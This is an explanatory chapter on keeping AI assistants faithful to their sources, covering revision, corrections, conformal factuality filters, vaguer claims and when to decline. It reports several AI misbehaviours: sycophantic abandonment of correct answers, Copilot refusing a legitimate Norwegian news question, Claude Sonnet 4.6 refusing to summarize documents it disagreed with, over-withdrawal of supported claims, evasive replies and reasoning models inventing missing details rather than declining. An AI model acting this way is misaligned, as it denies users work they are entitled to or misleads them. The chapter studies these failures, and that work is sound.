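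*Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) describes a writing system for scientists that rejects any revision introducing a number or comparison that can't be traced to approved evidence, and returns it to the human author. In a small test of citations, two commercial models under pressure to cover a topic invented up to 25% of their references. Under the system's rules, they invented none and marked the gaps with placeholders. The researchers describe their results on revision as preliminary.

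Sometimes more attempts at revision won't help. If the relevant part of the source is missing, the editor has nothing to copy from and may invent something if told to fix the claim anyway. If the passage is ambiguous, like the warning about patients over 70, an edit that settles the ambiguity introduces a new distortion, so the editor should keep the original wording.

An error is hardest to notice when the checker and the editor share it. If both treat "was associated with" as equivalent to "lowers", the checker won't flag the stronger wording and the editor won't restore the weaker one. Further rounds will only confirm the mistake. Even a checker from a different developer may have learned the same error from similar training text. For claims that could do serious harm, the safest course is to show a person the claim and the source passage together.

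### Correcting an answer the reader has seen

A system can fix a draft silently if nobody has read it. Once the answer is on the screen, the reader may already believe the distorted claim, and replacing the text doesn't correct that belief. A 75-year-old who read that the supplement works at any age may have closed the page and ordered some. A reader who returns may not notice the change. Zou and colleagues similarly note that rewriting a news summary from scratch can hide what has changed.

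A useful correction identifies the old claim, withdraws it and cites the relevant passage: "I told you earlier that the supplement works at any age. That was wrong. According to the abstract, the effect may not hold in patients over 70." The assistant should add that it reported the trial's size and length correctly, so that the reader doesn't discard the whole answer. An apology followed by a complete new answer is less helpful, because the reader has to work out which sentence was wrong. The assistant should point out any change that could alter the reader's conclusion, but it can fix a spelling mistake without comment.

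Sometimes an assistant revises an answer because the user objects to it. Language models tend to agree with the person they're talking to, which is called sycophancy, so an assistant may abandon a correct report because someone doubts it. An objection like "Are you sure? My doctor told me it works for everyone" resembles the yes-or-no questions that Dhuliawala and colleagues found unreliable, because it includes the answer the user expects.

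The assistant should treat an objection as a reason to check, not as evidence about the source. It can reread the abstract with an open question about age, ideally in a separate step without its earlier answer or the user's remark. If the abstract supports the earlier answer, the assistant should keep that answer and quote the relevant passage. The doctor may know of other studies and be right about the supplement, but that doesn't change what this abstract contains. If the user pastes in the full paper and it reports a clear effect in patients over 70, the assistant has a new source and good reason to change its answer.

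## Narrowing the answer to what can be supported

If a system can't revise a distorted claim because it has only part of the source or has already failed twice, it can still narrow the answer to what it can support. Narrowing is also the only remedy for which researchers have worked out a statistical guarantee, though that guarantee is more limited than it first appears.

### Dropping a claim or making it vaguer

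An assistant can narrow the supplement answer by dropping "The supplement works at any age" or replacing it with a less specific claim, such as "The result may not apply to everyone." Dropping the claim raises support from 2 of 4 claims to 2 of 3, but coverage stays at 0.4 because the false claim never conveyed the warning about older patients. The vaguer claim conveys part of the warning, but a 75-year-old can't tell that it applies to them.

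An assistant that has the whole abstract should revise the claim rather than narrow the answer. Narrowing makes more sense if the assistant has only the search snippet that breaks off after "4 mmHg". That snippet doesn't support even the vague version of the claim, so the claim has to be removed. The snippet does support "In one trial, the supplement was associated with a fall in blood pressure", which can replace the draft's first claim.

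A vaguer claim must follow from the source, not just from the draft. The draft's claim that "The supplement works at any age" implies "The supplement works for some adults", but the abstract doesn't, because the association it reports might have some other cause.

Removing detail can make a claim stronger. Cutting "with mild hypertension" from "The trial had 212 adults with mild hypertension" leaves a weaker claim that the abstract still implies. Cutting the same words from "The supplement helps adults with mild hypertension" leaves a claim about all adults, because this sentence generalizes rather than describing the people in one trial. A program that narrows an answer by deleting phrases therefore has to check the shortened claims against the source again.

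### Filtering claims with a statistical guarantee

A filter that drops doubtful claims needs a cutoff, and a developer who picks one by feel can't know how many errors will get through. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, set the cutoff with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases with known answers to keep a system's error rate below a chosen level. They call the result conformal factuality. It works as follows:

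1. Collect *n* questions like those the assistant will face, and have it answer them.
2. Split each answer into claims and give each claim a score, with a higher score meaning that the claim is more likely to be supported.
3. Have people label every claim as supported or unsupported.
4. For each answer, find the cutoff above which every remaining claim is supported. This is the highest score of any unsupported claim.
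5. Sort the *n* cutoffs from smallest to largest and pick one by the formula below.
6. In each new answer, keep only the claims that score above the chosen cutoff, and have a model join them into a text.

Suppose an answer has four claims that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and only the one at 0.6 is unsupported. The cutoff for that answer is 0.6, so the filter keeps the top two claims and removes the supported claim at 0.3 along with the unsupported one.

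The formula for the fifth step uses α, the share of answers that the developer will allow to contain an unsupported claim:

> rank = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With 99 calibration answers and α = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the filter uses the 90th smallest cutoff.

To see why this works, suppose someone also labelled the claims in the answer to a new question and found its cutoff. If the new question comes from the same pool as the other 99, its cutoff is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking (ignoring ties). In 90 of those places, it is no higher than the 90th calibration cutoff, so the filter removes every unsupported claim. In the other ten, at least one remains. The formula has *n* + 1 instead of *n* because the ranking includes the new question.

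The guarantee would hold even with random scores, but the filter would have to delete many more correct claims. Mohri and Hashimoto got their best practical results by having GPT-4 write five more answers to the same question and scoring each claim by how many of them contained it. A model that invents a date will often invent a different one next time, so made-up details tend to score low.

They tested the method on 50 questions from each of three sets, checking claims with Google. In biographies, fewer than a third of GPT-4's original answers were free of unsupported claims. Filtering raised that share to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. On questions people typed into Google, filtering raised the share by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, it raised the share by about as much and removed a tenth.

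### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee holds on average across similar questions. At a 90% target, about nine answers in ten will contain no unsupported claim, but the guarantee can't be used to tell whether the supplement answer is one of those nine. The target also doesn't mean that 90% of the claims in an answer are right. *IntroConformal* (2026), a method for image descriptions, provides a looser guarantee of that kind by limiting the average share of unsupported claims among those it keeps.

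The guarantee is also only an average, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that it may not hold evenly across topics or types of question. An assistant could meet its 90% target by doing very well on history and badly on medicine. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) calibrates separately for each group of questions, which solves this for groups the developer has identified and has enough labelled answers for.

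The share of fully correct answers also depends on which answers are used for calibration. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their questions into random halves, calibrating on one and testing on the other. The standard deviation of that share across splits was about nine percentage points. They expect larger calibration sets to reduce this variation.

The guarantee fails if new answers differ from the calibration answers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, calibrated a filter on claims written by GPT-4 and then used it on claims from smaller open models. The share of fully factual answers could fall below the target, especially on mathematics problems. In another test, they replaced up to half of the true claims with plausible false ones, and reliability dropped sharply. Adding similar false claims to the calibration set raised it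 again, but the stricter cutoff left many more answers empty. A developer who switches to a new model should therefore calibrate again, though this won't help with kinds of error that are missing from the calibration answers.

An empty answer counts as a success by definition, because it contains no unsupported claim, and the system has in effect declined to answer. A high success rate may therefore come largely from empty answers.

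### How much survives the filter

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured this for systems that use the results of one search to write the next query. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini on 60 questions from each of three sets. Without a filter, 56% to 76% of answers were fully supported. With a filter set to a 95% target, 96% to 97% were, but the filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims and left between about half and nine-tenths of the answers empty.

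The worst case was GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. At the 95% target, fewer than one answer in ten had any content left, and only 72% of those were fully supported, compared with 70% of the non-empty answers at the 80% target. Nearly all of the apparent gain in reliability between the two targets came from deleting whole answers.

In a follow-up, *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) used the newer GPT-6 Luna and let it decide when to search again. The table shows two of the three question sets.

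| Question set | Target | Answers with any content | Claims kept | Fully supported, among answers with content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | No filter | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| Natural Questions | 80% | 79% | 63% | 78% |
| Natural Questions | 90% | 51% | 36% | 85% |
| Natural Questions | 95% | 17% | 11% | 89% |
| TriviaQA | No filter | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| TriviaQA | 80% | 98% | 98% | 86% |
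| TriviaQA | 90% | 74% | 70% | 89% |
| TriviaQA | 95% | 51% | 43% | 96% |

Here the visible answers did improve as the target rose, though on Natural Questions they never reached 95%. The official success rate adds the empty answers back in:

> success rate = share empty + (share with content × share of those fully supported)

For Natural Questions at the 95% target, this gives 0.83 + (0.17 × 0.89), or about 98%. But a user who asks 100 questions and gets 17 answers, two of them containing something unsupported, would probably not call the system 98% reliable.

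The 80% target seems the better trade-off on Natural Questions, where it removes a little over a third of the claims and leaves about four answers in five with some content. On TriviaQA, it changes almost nothing because the answers already met it. Because the same target can remove very different amounts of content, a developer has to measure the loss for each kind of question.

The small calibration sets and the 95% target probably made the losses in these experiments larger. Each filter had only 30 calibration answers, so the formula gives a rank of ⌈31 × 0.95⌉ = 30, which is the highest cutoff. A single unsupported claim with a very high score could then determine how much of every later answer was kept. With 99 calibration answers, the formula would give the 95th-lowest cutoff, and the exact values of the four above it would not matter.

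The scores were also crude, since they measured how closely a claim resembled a retrieved passage in meaning and how closely that passage resembled the query. A claim can resemble a passage that contradicts it. "The supplement works at any age" and "The effect may not hold in patients over 70" cover much the same subject, so this kind of score might not separate them. If unsupported claims score nearly as high as supported ones, the filter can't remove the unsupported claims without also removing most of the supported ones.

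Better scoring helps, but it doesn't remove the trade-off. In Chen and colleagues' biography tests, small entailment models scored claims at least as well as much larger language models did. At strict targets, however, every scoring method they compared lost a large share of the true claims. They also suggest checking whether the filtered text still contains enough correct information to answer the question, which is more useful than checking whether it contains anything at all.

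### Making a doubtful claim vaguer

If an answer consists of a single claim, a filter can only keep it or remove the whole answer. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) replaces the claim with a vaguer one. A model answers the same question 100 times, and the system groups answers that mean the same thing. The most common answer forms the first set. The system then builds larger sets by adding the answers closest in meaning to that one, so each set contains the one before. For each set, another model writes a claim that fits the answers inside it and excludes those outside.

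If the question is when Brexit happened, the most common answer might be 2020, with 2019 and 2016 as alternatives. The system would add 2019 first, even if 2016 came up more often, because "in 2019 or 2020" is more natural than a claim that includes 2016 and 2020 but skips the years between. When the researchers asked where the singer Pepi Litman was born, the answers widened from Kiev to "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", and then to a similar center anywhere in Ukraine.

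A calibration step chooses how large the set must be to reach a given accuracy. Jiang and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3 8B on SimpleQA, which consists of short factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4, and on 4,289 items from Natural Questions. On both, accuracy rose as the claims became vaguer, and it stayed within the range guaranteed by the calibration. On SimpleQA, accuracy was close to the bottom of that range, which suggests that the claims were not much vaguer than necessary.

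The small model became more accurate on SimpleQA than GPT-4o, which had scored 38.2%. But this comparison makes the method look better than it is, because Jiang and colleagues changed the scoring so that it didn't penalize vague answers. An answer like "somewhere in Europe" is easier to get right than the name of a town, and it may be of no use to the person asking.

They also trained a model on these examples to rewrite claims directly. It kept the founding date of the United States at every level of caution. For a less well-known person, it changed "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to "in the year 1994" at a middle level and "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate" at a stricter one. Giving only the year narrows the claim properly, because the full date implies it. The last version fails the test because nothing about 8 May implies that it is an unusual birthday, and it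 gives the reader no useful information about Díaz.

Unlike filtering, this approach keeps something from every claim, but it is less suited to reporting a source because the nested sets come from the model's own answers. If a model misread the supplement abstract the same way 90 times out of 100, the sets would start from that misreading and widen around it. An assistant that has the source should base the vaguer claim on the passage instead.

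### Asking the model to narrow its own answer

Sampling 100 answers to every question takes a lot of computation, and telling the model how reliable to be would be much simpler. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, tried this with biographies written by Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023. They added a line to the prompt asking for information the model was, for example, 90% confident in. They also removed the least certain facts from a set of answers until the rest met a given standard, then trained a version of the model on those answers. The table shows the percentage of biographies in which the required share of facts was correct according to Wikipedia.

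| Method | At least 80% correct | At least 90% correct | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 15.9 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Instruction only | 14.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Instruction and training | 18.7 | 12.6 | 23.6 |

The instruction alone achieved nothing. Training helped, most of all when the request was for only correct facts, but more than three-quarters of those biographies still contained an error. The trained model met the strictest request more often than the easier ones, possibly because that request produces very short biographies, which have fewer facts to get wrong. Gong and colleagues say that larger models remain to be tested, so the instruction alone may work better on current models.

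The study of defensive revisions showed that a newer model can cut a text too readily. Liao and colleagues also had a judge model label the original claims, and found that GPT models withdrew overstated claims at least twice as often as supported ones, so the cuts weren't random. But about a third of the claims that GPT-6 Astra withdrew were ones the judge had labelled as supported. That share may be too high, since the two students who read the full papers never agreed that a withdrawn claim was supported.

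### True of the world or true to the source

Most of these tests measured accuracy, not faithfulness to a source. Mohri and Hashimoto used Google to check claims, Gong and colleagues used Wikipedia, and Jiang and colleagues used reference answers and Wikipedia. A faithful summary of a recipe for a cow-egg omelette would score badly on such tests, and a filter calibrated on them would remove the cow eggs from the summary even though the recipe includes them.

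Some of the studies come closer to measuring faithfulness to a source. Chen and colleagues gave a reference text to the model that wrote the answers and, in most tests, to the one that scored the claims. In Rehman and Yeh's first study, the checking model received the retrieved passages as well as a reference answer. *IntroConformal* counts a claim as unsupported if the image doesn't show it, even if the claim is true.

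The proof applies unchanged to faithfulness, because it works for any definition of "supported" that the labels follow. But the guarantee covers exaggeration only if the people labelling the calibration answers mark exaggerated claims as unsupported. If they look only for invented facts, they will accept "The supplement lowers blood pressure". None of these studies seems to report separately on claims that a filter should reject only because they are too strong or too broad.

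The scores also need to change, from counting how often a claim appears in other answers to comparing the claim with the source passage. Counting measures the model's consistency, and a model can consistently overstate a source. If all five extra answers turn "was associated with" into "lowers", the distorted claim gets the highest possible score. Comparison with the source is a better basis, though earlier tests showed that the checkers that do this have trouble with small changes in wording.

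### When the filter drops the caveat

A filter can turn a faithful answer into a misleading one even when the labels are correct. Suppose it receives the revised supplement answer, in which every claim is supported, and keeps only the claims that appear in more than three of five other answers. The invented scores below show how many of those five answers contain each claim.

| Claim | Found in | Result |
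|---|---|---|
| The supplement was associated with lower blood pressure in adults with mild hypertension. | 5 of 5 | Kept |
| The trial had 212 adults. | 5 of 5 | Kept |
| It lasted 12 weeks. | 4 of 5 | Kept |
| The effect may not hold in patients over 70. | 2 of 5 | Dropped |

Support is 1 before and after filtering, so the filtered answer counts as a success under the guarantee. But it no longer gives a 75-year-old reader the one sentence about people their age, so by the reader test it distorts the abstract. Filtering seems especially likely to remove caveats when scores depend on how often a claim is repeated across extra answers, since a model that often omits caveats will omit them from those answers too.

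One of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples comes close to this. Asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people of that name and added that it was hard to give details without knowing which one the user meant. The filtered answer describes only Sleepy John Estes, a blues guitarist born in 1899. The remaining text is true of the guitarist, but a user who wanted the American football player could not tell from it that there was more than one John Estes.

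Checking each claim separately is unlikely to catch such cases. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built misleading summaries from events that all appear in the source. They took 1,303 summaries of television episodes and literary works, split each into events, and had a model retell the events in a different order. In one example, a man is violent, and his girlfriend leaves him and later goes out with someone else. In the reordered version, her evening out seems to provoke the violence.

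A method that had GPT-4o-mini check each fact separately scored 50.5% at telling the honest summaries from the misleading ones, where 50% is guessing. The same model scored 64.2% when it compared the whole summary with the source, the best result among the existing checkers tested. Newer models may do better. Reordering events differs from deleting a caveat, but both leave supported claims that mislead when read together.

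One natural reply is to filter related claims as a group. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) does this for mathematical reasoning. An ordinary filter might remove the second step of a solution but keep a third step that begins "Setting these equal", even though one of the two things to set equal was in the removed step. The paper's method uses GPT-4o to map which claims depend on which others. It keeps a claim only if it also keeps everything that claim depends on, and it calibrates using these connected groups instead of single claims.

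On a set of competition problems, the method reached 90% reliability while keeping close to 80% of the claims. At that level, 64% of the error-free solutions still contained the correct final answer, the same share as with an ordinary filter. The method helped more than the ordinary filter when the researchers asked the model to complete the filtered solutions. With a 95% target, the model's error rate fell from 28% to 10% with the method and to 26% with the ordinary filter.

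However, such a map lets the method drop a caveat and keep the finding it qualifies. "The effect may not hold in patients over 70" depends on the claim about the association, because "the effect" refers to it, so the method would drop the caveat if it dropped the claim. But the claim makes sense without the caveat, so it would stay if the method dropped only the caveat. To prevent this, a developer would have to add a link in the other direction, making each finding depend on its caveats.

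It's also unclear how well a model could draw the map. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that coherent factuality assumes access to the true links between claims, which may not be available. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried to map biographies, the results were nonsensical and contained loops, because facts about a person's life don't follow from one another as steps in a proof do. Many facts about a clinical trial don't either. Linking caveats to findings is a smaller task, since a model would only have to decide which claims each caveat limits, but nobody seems to have tested how well models do this.

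A developer could instead keep the finding and its caveat together when splitting the answer into claims. *JointCQ* (2025), a method for detecting false claims, requires each claim to make sense by itself and the whole list to include all the checkable information. Those rules would still allow the finding and the caveat to be separated, because each makes sense by itself and both would be on the list. The developer would need to add another rule that keeps a finding and its caveat in one claim: "The supplement was associated with lower blood pressure in adults with mild hypertension, but the effect may not hold in patients over 70."

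The filter would then keep or drop the whole sentence. If it scored the sentence against the abstract, the sentence should score high, since both halves closely follow the source. If the score still fell below the cutoff, the reader would learn only the size and length of the trial. That wouldn't help someone much in deciding whether to take the supplement, but it wouldn't suggest that the finding applies to people over 70.

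## Declining to answer, in whole or in part

If a filter removes every claim from an answer, the user may get a blank reply. With an open refusal, they at least know that something is missing. They still lose information, so declining makes most sense when the assistant can't retrieve the missing passage and a shorter answer would mislead.

### Refusing, evading and leaving things out

An assistant can decline all of a question or only part of it. When it declines part, it answers what the source supports and says what it left unanswered. Two other kinds of reply are easy to confuse with declining. In an evasion, the assistant talks around the question without admitting that it hasn't answered. In a silently shortened answer, it drops the doubtful part and presents the rest as complete.

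Suppose a 75-year-old asks "Will this supplement work for me?" and the assistant has only the search snippet that breaks off after "4 mmHg".

| Reply | Example | What the user can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Full refusal | I can't tell you whether the supplement works. | There is no answer |
| Partial refusal | In one trial, the supplement was associated with a mean fall of 4 mmHg. I can't tell whether that holds at your age. | Which part is missing |
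| Evasion | Blood pressure depends on many things, and everyone is different. | Very little, because it looks like an answer |
| Silently shortened answer | In one trial, the supplement was associated with a mean fall of 4 mmHg. | Nothing seems to be missing |

The partial refusal and the shortened answer give the same finding in the same words, but someone who has just mentioned their own case will probably take the shortened answer as a yes.

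The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* gives a real example of evasion. The Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked Copilot whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Copilot replied that it would check and asked for a moment, but RTBF couldn't get a further response. The reply contained no false claim, but it left the user waiting for an answer.

Hedging a claim does not count as partly declining to answer. "The supplement may work at your age" still makes a claim about the user's age that nothing in the snippet supports.

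### What a useful refusal contains

If an assistant says only "I can't help with that", the user doesn't know whether to rephrase the question, look elsewhere or give up. A refusal is useful when the assistant explains what it couldn't establish and why, and reports what the source does support, with the passage or a link so the user can check.

Suppose the user has photographed the supplement abstract, and the last sentence, the one about patients over 70, is too blurred to read. The assistant could write:

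> I can't tell you whether the supplement is likely to work at 75. The last sentence of the abstract is too blurred to read in your photo, and the rest doesn't give the participants' ages. It reports a 12-week trial of 212 adults with mild hypertension, in which "the supplement was associated with a mean fall of 4 mmHg in systolic pressure." If you send a sharper photo, I can check whether the last sentence mentions age.

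The assistant should give the correct reason for declining, because it determines what the user should do next. If the assistant couldn't read the passage, the user can send it again. If the source never mentions age, the user needs a different source. If the passage is ambiguous, the user may want to read it and decide what it means.

Giving a wrong reason for declining also misreports the source. "The abstract doesn't mention age" would be false here, even though the assistant saw no mention of it. Perplexity made this mistake when it told the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that RTP had no information on why people hate Tesla, although RTP had published articles on the subject.

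In another case from the toolkit, Perplexity found nothing about Musk's alleged salute on the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB. It concluded that, according to the site, Musk had not made one, though GPB had neither confirmed nor denied it. An assistant that finds nothing should say only that it found nothing and where it looked.

### How rarely assistants decline questions about the news

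*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and BBC study behind the toolkit, counted both errors and refusals. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

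Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without being told which assistant had written them. They found a significant issue in 45% of the answers. Of all answers, 31% had serious problems with sourcing, 20% with inaccuracy and 14% with missing context. Gemini raised the average considerably, with a significant issue in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing. The other three assistants had one in 30% to 37% of their answers.

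The assistants declined to answer 17 of the 3,113 questions, about 0.5%, counting extra ones on local news. At least one refusal was plainly wrong. When the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked about the Frosta case, in which a doctor is accused of abusing patients, Copilot replied that the topic was off-limits. The case was one of the biggest news stories in Norway, and NRK had covered it closely. The toolkit lists refusing a legitimate news question as a failure in its own right and usually attributes such refusals to safety restrictions that developers add.

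The EBU and BBC left refusals out of the error figures. There were only 17 refusals, so this made almost no difference, but under this rule an assistant could improve its score by declining every hard question. A future round would need to report wrongful refusals next to errors.

The two rates also don't measure how many of the faulty answers should have been refusals. ChatGPT's outdated answer about the pope, for example, only needed revising. The Myanmar question is a better candidate for declining in part. Several assistants repeated an early estimate of 10,000 to 100,000 deaths without making clear that it was a forecast. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE noted that the US Geological Survey's model had given that range a probability of only 35%. An assistant could have reported the confirmed toll so far, explained the forecast, and added that it couldn't give a final figure. One BBC evaluator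 complained that Gemini filled such gaps with explanation when it should have said "we don't know".

The EBU and BBC suggest that assistants make more errors when they try to answer everything, but their own comparison over time doesn't clearly support this. In an earlier BBC study, assistants refused 3% of questions, and 51% of their answers had a significant issue. In the BBC's part of the later study, 37% did, even though refusals had become rarer across the study as a whole. But the later questions were less likely to concern fast-moving stories, which may have made them easier.

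The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, it was still citing the October 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, 10% of people in a Reuters Institute survey were using chatbots for news.

A Polish research company has since repeated the test on a smaller scale (Markowska, 2026, *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*). The company put 60 queries to each of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity and found a significant error in 46% of the answers, with serious sourcing problems in 27% and serious inaccuracy in 19%. The error rate was 33% for material from national newspapers and 60% for specialist magazines on subjects such as health and gardening. Markowska gives no refusal rate.

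Users can't easily tell which answers an assistant should have withheld. In May 2026, the startup Forum AI reported on more than 3,100 questions it had put to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. The answers that looked most professional and had the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain buried errors. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so the exact rates depend on that model's accuracy.

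### Counting errors and refusals together

An assistant can reduce its errors to zero by refusing everything, so a fair test needs two measures:

> accuracy when answering = correct answers ÷ answers given
>
> wrongful refusal rate = answerable questions declined ÷ all answerable questions

A question is answerable here if the assistant's source supports an answer, and an answer is correct if it is faithful to that source. The invented figures below show how the measures change. An assistant receives 100 questions about a set of documents that contain the answers to 80 of them.

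| Policy | Answers given | Correct | Accuracy when answering | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 100 | 70 | 70% | 0 of 80 (0%) |
| Decline when in doubt | 80 | 66 | 82.5% | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Decline unless nearly certain | 50 | 46 | 92% | 32 of 80 (40%) |

Moving from the first policy to the second removes 16 wrong answers and four correct ones. Moving from the second to the third removes only ten more wrong answers, along with another 20 correct ones. Whether the third policy is better than the second depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

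Real assistants moved in the opposite direction when they gained access to web search. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims in circulation and records whether they debunk the claims, repeat them or give no response. The figures below come from its *August 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024), *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) and *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). The last column shows debunks as a share of the responses that gave an answer.

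| Audit | Debunked | Repeated | No response | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 51% | 18% | 31% | 74% |
| July 2025 | 75% | 20% | 5% | 79% |
| August 2025 | 65% | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard calls the change between August 2024 and August 2025 a structural trade-off. The chatbots stopped declining to answer, began to draw on unreliable websites, and repeated almost twice as many false claims. Other audits make this account less convincing than it would be from those two alone.

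The July audit makes it less convincing. By then the chatbots had almost stopped declining, yet they repeated only slightly more false claims than a year earlier. Apparently, they now correctly answered most of the questions they used to decline. The share of false claims they repeated then rose by 15 points in a month, while non-responses fell by only five. A different set of false claims could explain much of that rise, and the July audit also covered 11 chatbots instead of ten.

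The direction of the trend also depends on whether a refusal counts as a failure. NewsGuard counted refusals as failures in 2024, which gave a failure rate of 49%. By the same rule, the rate fell to 35% in August 2025. The chatbots gave 14 more correct answers per 100 questions than the year before, but also 17 more false ones.

The 2024 refusals may not have been wrongful. A chatbot that couldn't search the web had no source for recent events, so declining was the honest response, even though each false claim had a documented correction. The same refusal would be wrongful from a chatbot that had the correction in its search results.

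A newer test suggests that the August 2025 result was unusually bad. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot pointed out the mistake. This was better than refusing because the user learned what had happened and what was wrong with the question.

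### Whether models decline when they should

Researchers test whether models decline at the right moments by giving them questions that have no proper answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 such questions in 20 datasets, along with answerable ones for comparison. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer, while others rest on a false premise or lack a necessary detail. For example, a dog's owner asks how much of a drug to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The researchers also made new unanswerable questions by deleting everything before the final question in math and science problems.

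Their main measure is recall:

> recall = questions the model rightly declined ÷ questions it should have declined

A judge model decided whether each response counted as declining, and it agreed with human labels on about 88% of a sample. Its definition was broad enough that a response can count if it only expresses uncertainty or adds a caveat, so "The supplement works at any age, though the evidence for older patients is uncertain" might count as declining. The recall figures are therefore probably higher than they would be under the definition used here.

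Even so, recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Model size hardly mattered, as versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) had almost the same average recall. When models did decline, they were usually right to, so the common failure was answering questions they should have declined.

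Training models to reason step by step made them worse at declining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than versions without this training. They sometimes noted in their working that information was missing but still gave a definite answer, often after inventing the missing detail. Longer reasoning produced more correct answers on reasoning tasks but generally reduced abstention further.

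There are two explanations for this. Kirichenko and colleagues think that models can't reason properly about uncertainty. A carefully written system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) made the models decline more often, but the researchers don't expect it to fix the underlying problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) instead found that reasoning models can tell internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to decline when it isn't.

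The second explanation fits the models that noticed a gap and answered anyway. It also fits the way developers train and test models. The EBU and BBC cite OpenAI researchers who argue that training and evaluation reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model can only gain by guessing. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the last stage of training for the Tulu 3 models, which rewards answers that a program can verify, reduced abstention. If this explanation is right, developers could reduce guessing by changing what they reward.

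The models in *AbstentionBench* date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may behave differently. As described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to summarize documents it disagreed with. It had the full text each time, so it should not have refused. These refusals suggest that a model can decline too readily when it disagrees with a claim, whether or not it has learned to decline when a source is incomplete.

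Most of the questions in *AbstentionBench* don't ask for a report on a source. *Sufficient Context* (2024) is closer to that task because it examines systems that retrieve text before they answer. An automatic rater sorts the cases by whether the retrieved text contains enough to answer the question. Models often invented answers even when the text was sufficient, so retrieving the right passage doesn't guarantee an accurate answer.

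The researchers also built a method that lets a system decline to answer some questions. With Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, it reduced invented answers by 2–10% among the questions the system still answered, a modest gain given that it left the others unanswered.

The rater also gives a single yes or no for each question, which doesn't suit partial refusals. The supplement snippet is enough to report the fall of 4 mmHg but not to say anything about people of 75. A system that relied on a single yes or no would either withhold the finding needlessly or risk inventing the part about age. The researchers propose a graded score as future work, and an assistant could also split the question into parts and check each one. They tested neither idea, and they didn't test summaries.

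### When a company withdraws the feature

A company can also decline on its assistant's behalf by switching a feature off. In January 2025, Apple suspended the AI summaries that iPhones show in place of a batch of notifications from news and entertainment apps. The BBC had complained in December 2024 about a summary of its alerts that falsely said Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering a health insurance executive, had shot himself.

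iPhone users lost a way to skim many alerts at once, but they got back the headlines that the publishers had written, which are already short. Few withdrawals have such a good substitute. The summaries returned with iOS 26 in September 2025. Users could choose whether to have them for news apps, and a warning explained that summarizing might change the meaning of a headline. A general warning of this kind is a disclaimer, and it doesn't help anyone identify the headline that is wrong.

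Google's withdrawal in January 2026 was narrower. The Guardian had reported that the AI Overview for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" listed numbers without allowing for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries* reports that Google then removed the summary for that search and for a similar one about liver function tests. At first, the reworded search "lft reference range" still produced a summary. Several hours after The Guardian's article, the reworded searches no longer did, according to iAfrica's *Google Pulls Some AI Overviews After Report Flags Misleading Health Information*.

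Users got the ordinary search results instead of a quick list of figures. In some cases, the top result was The Guardian's article about the removal. Google still offered the same search in AI Mode, its separate chatbot-style search, so people could get an AI answer with an extra click.

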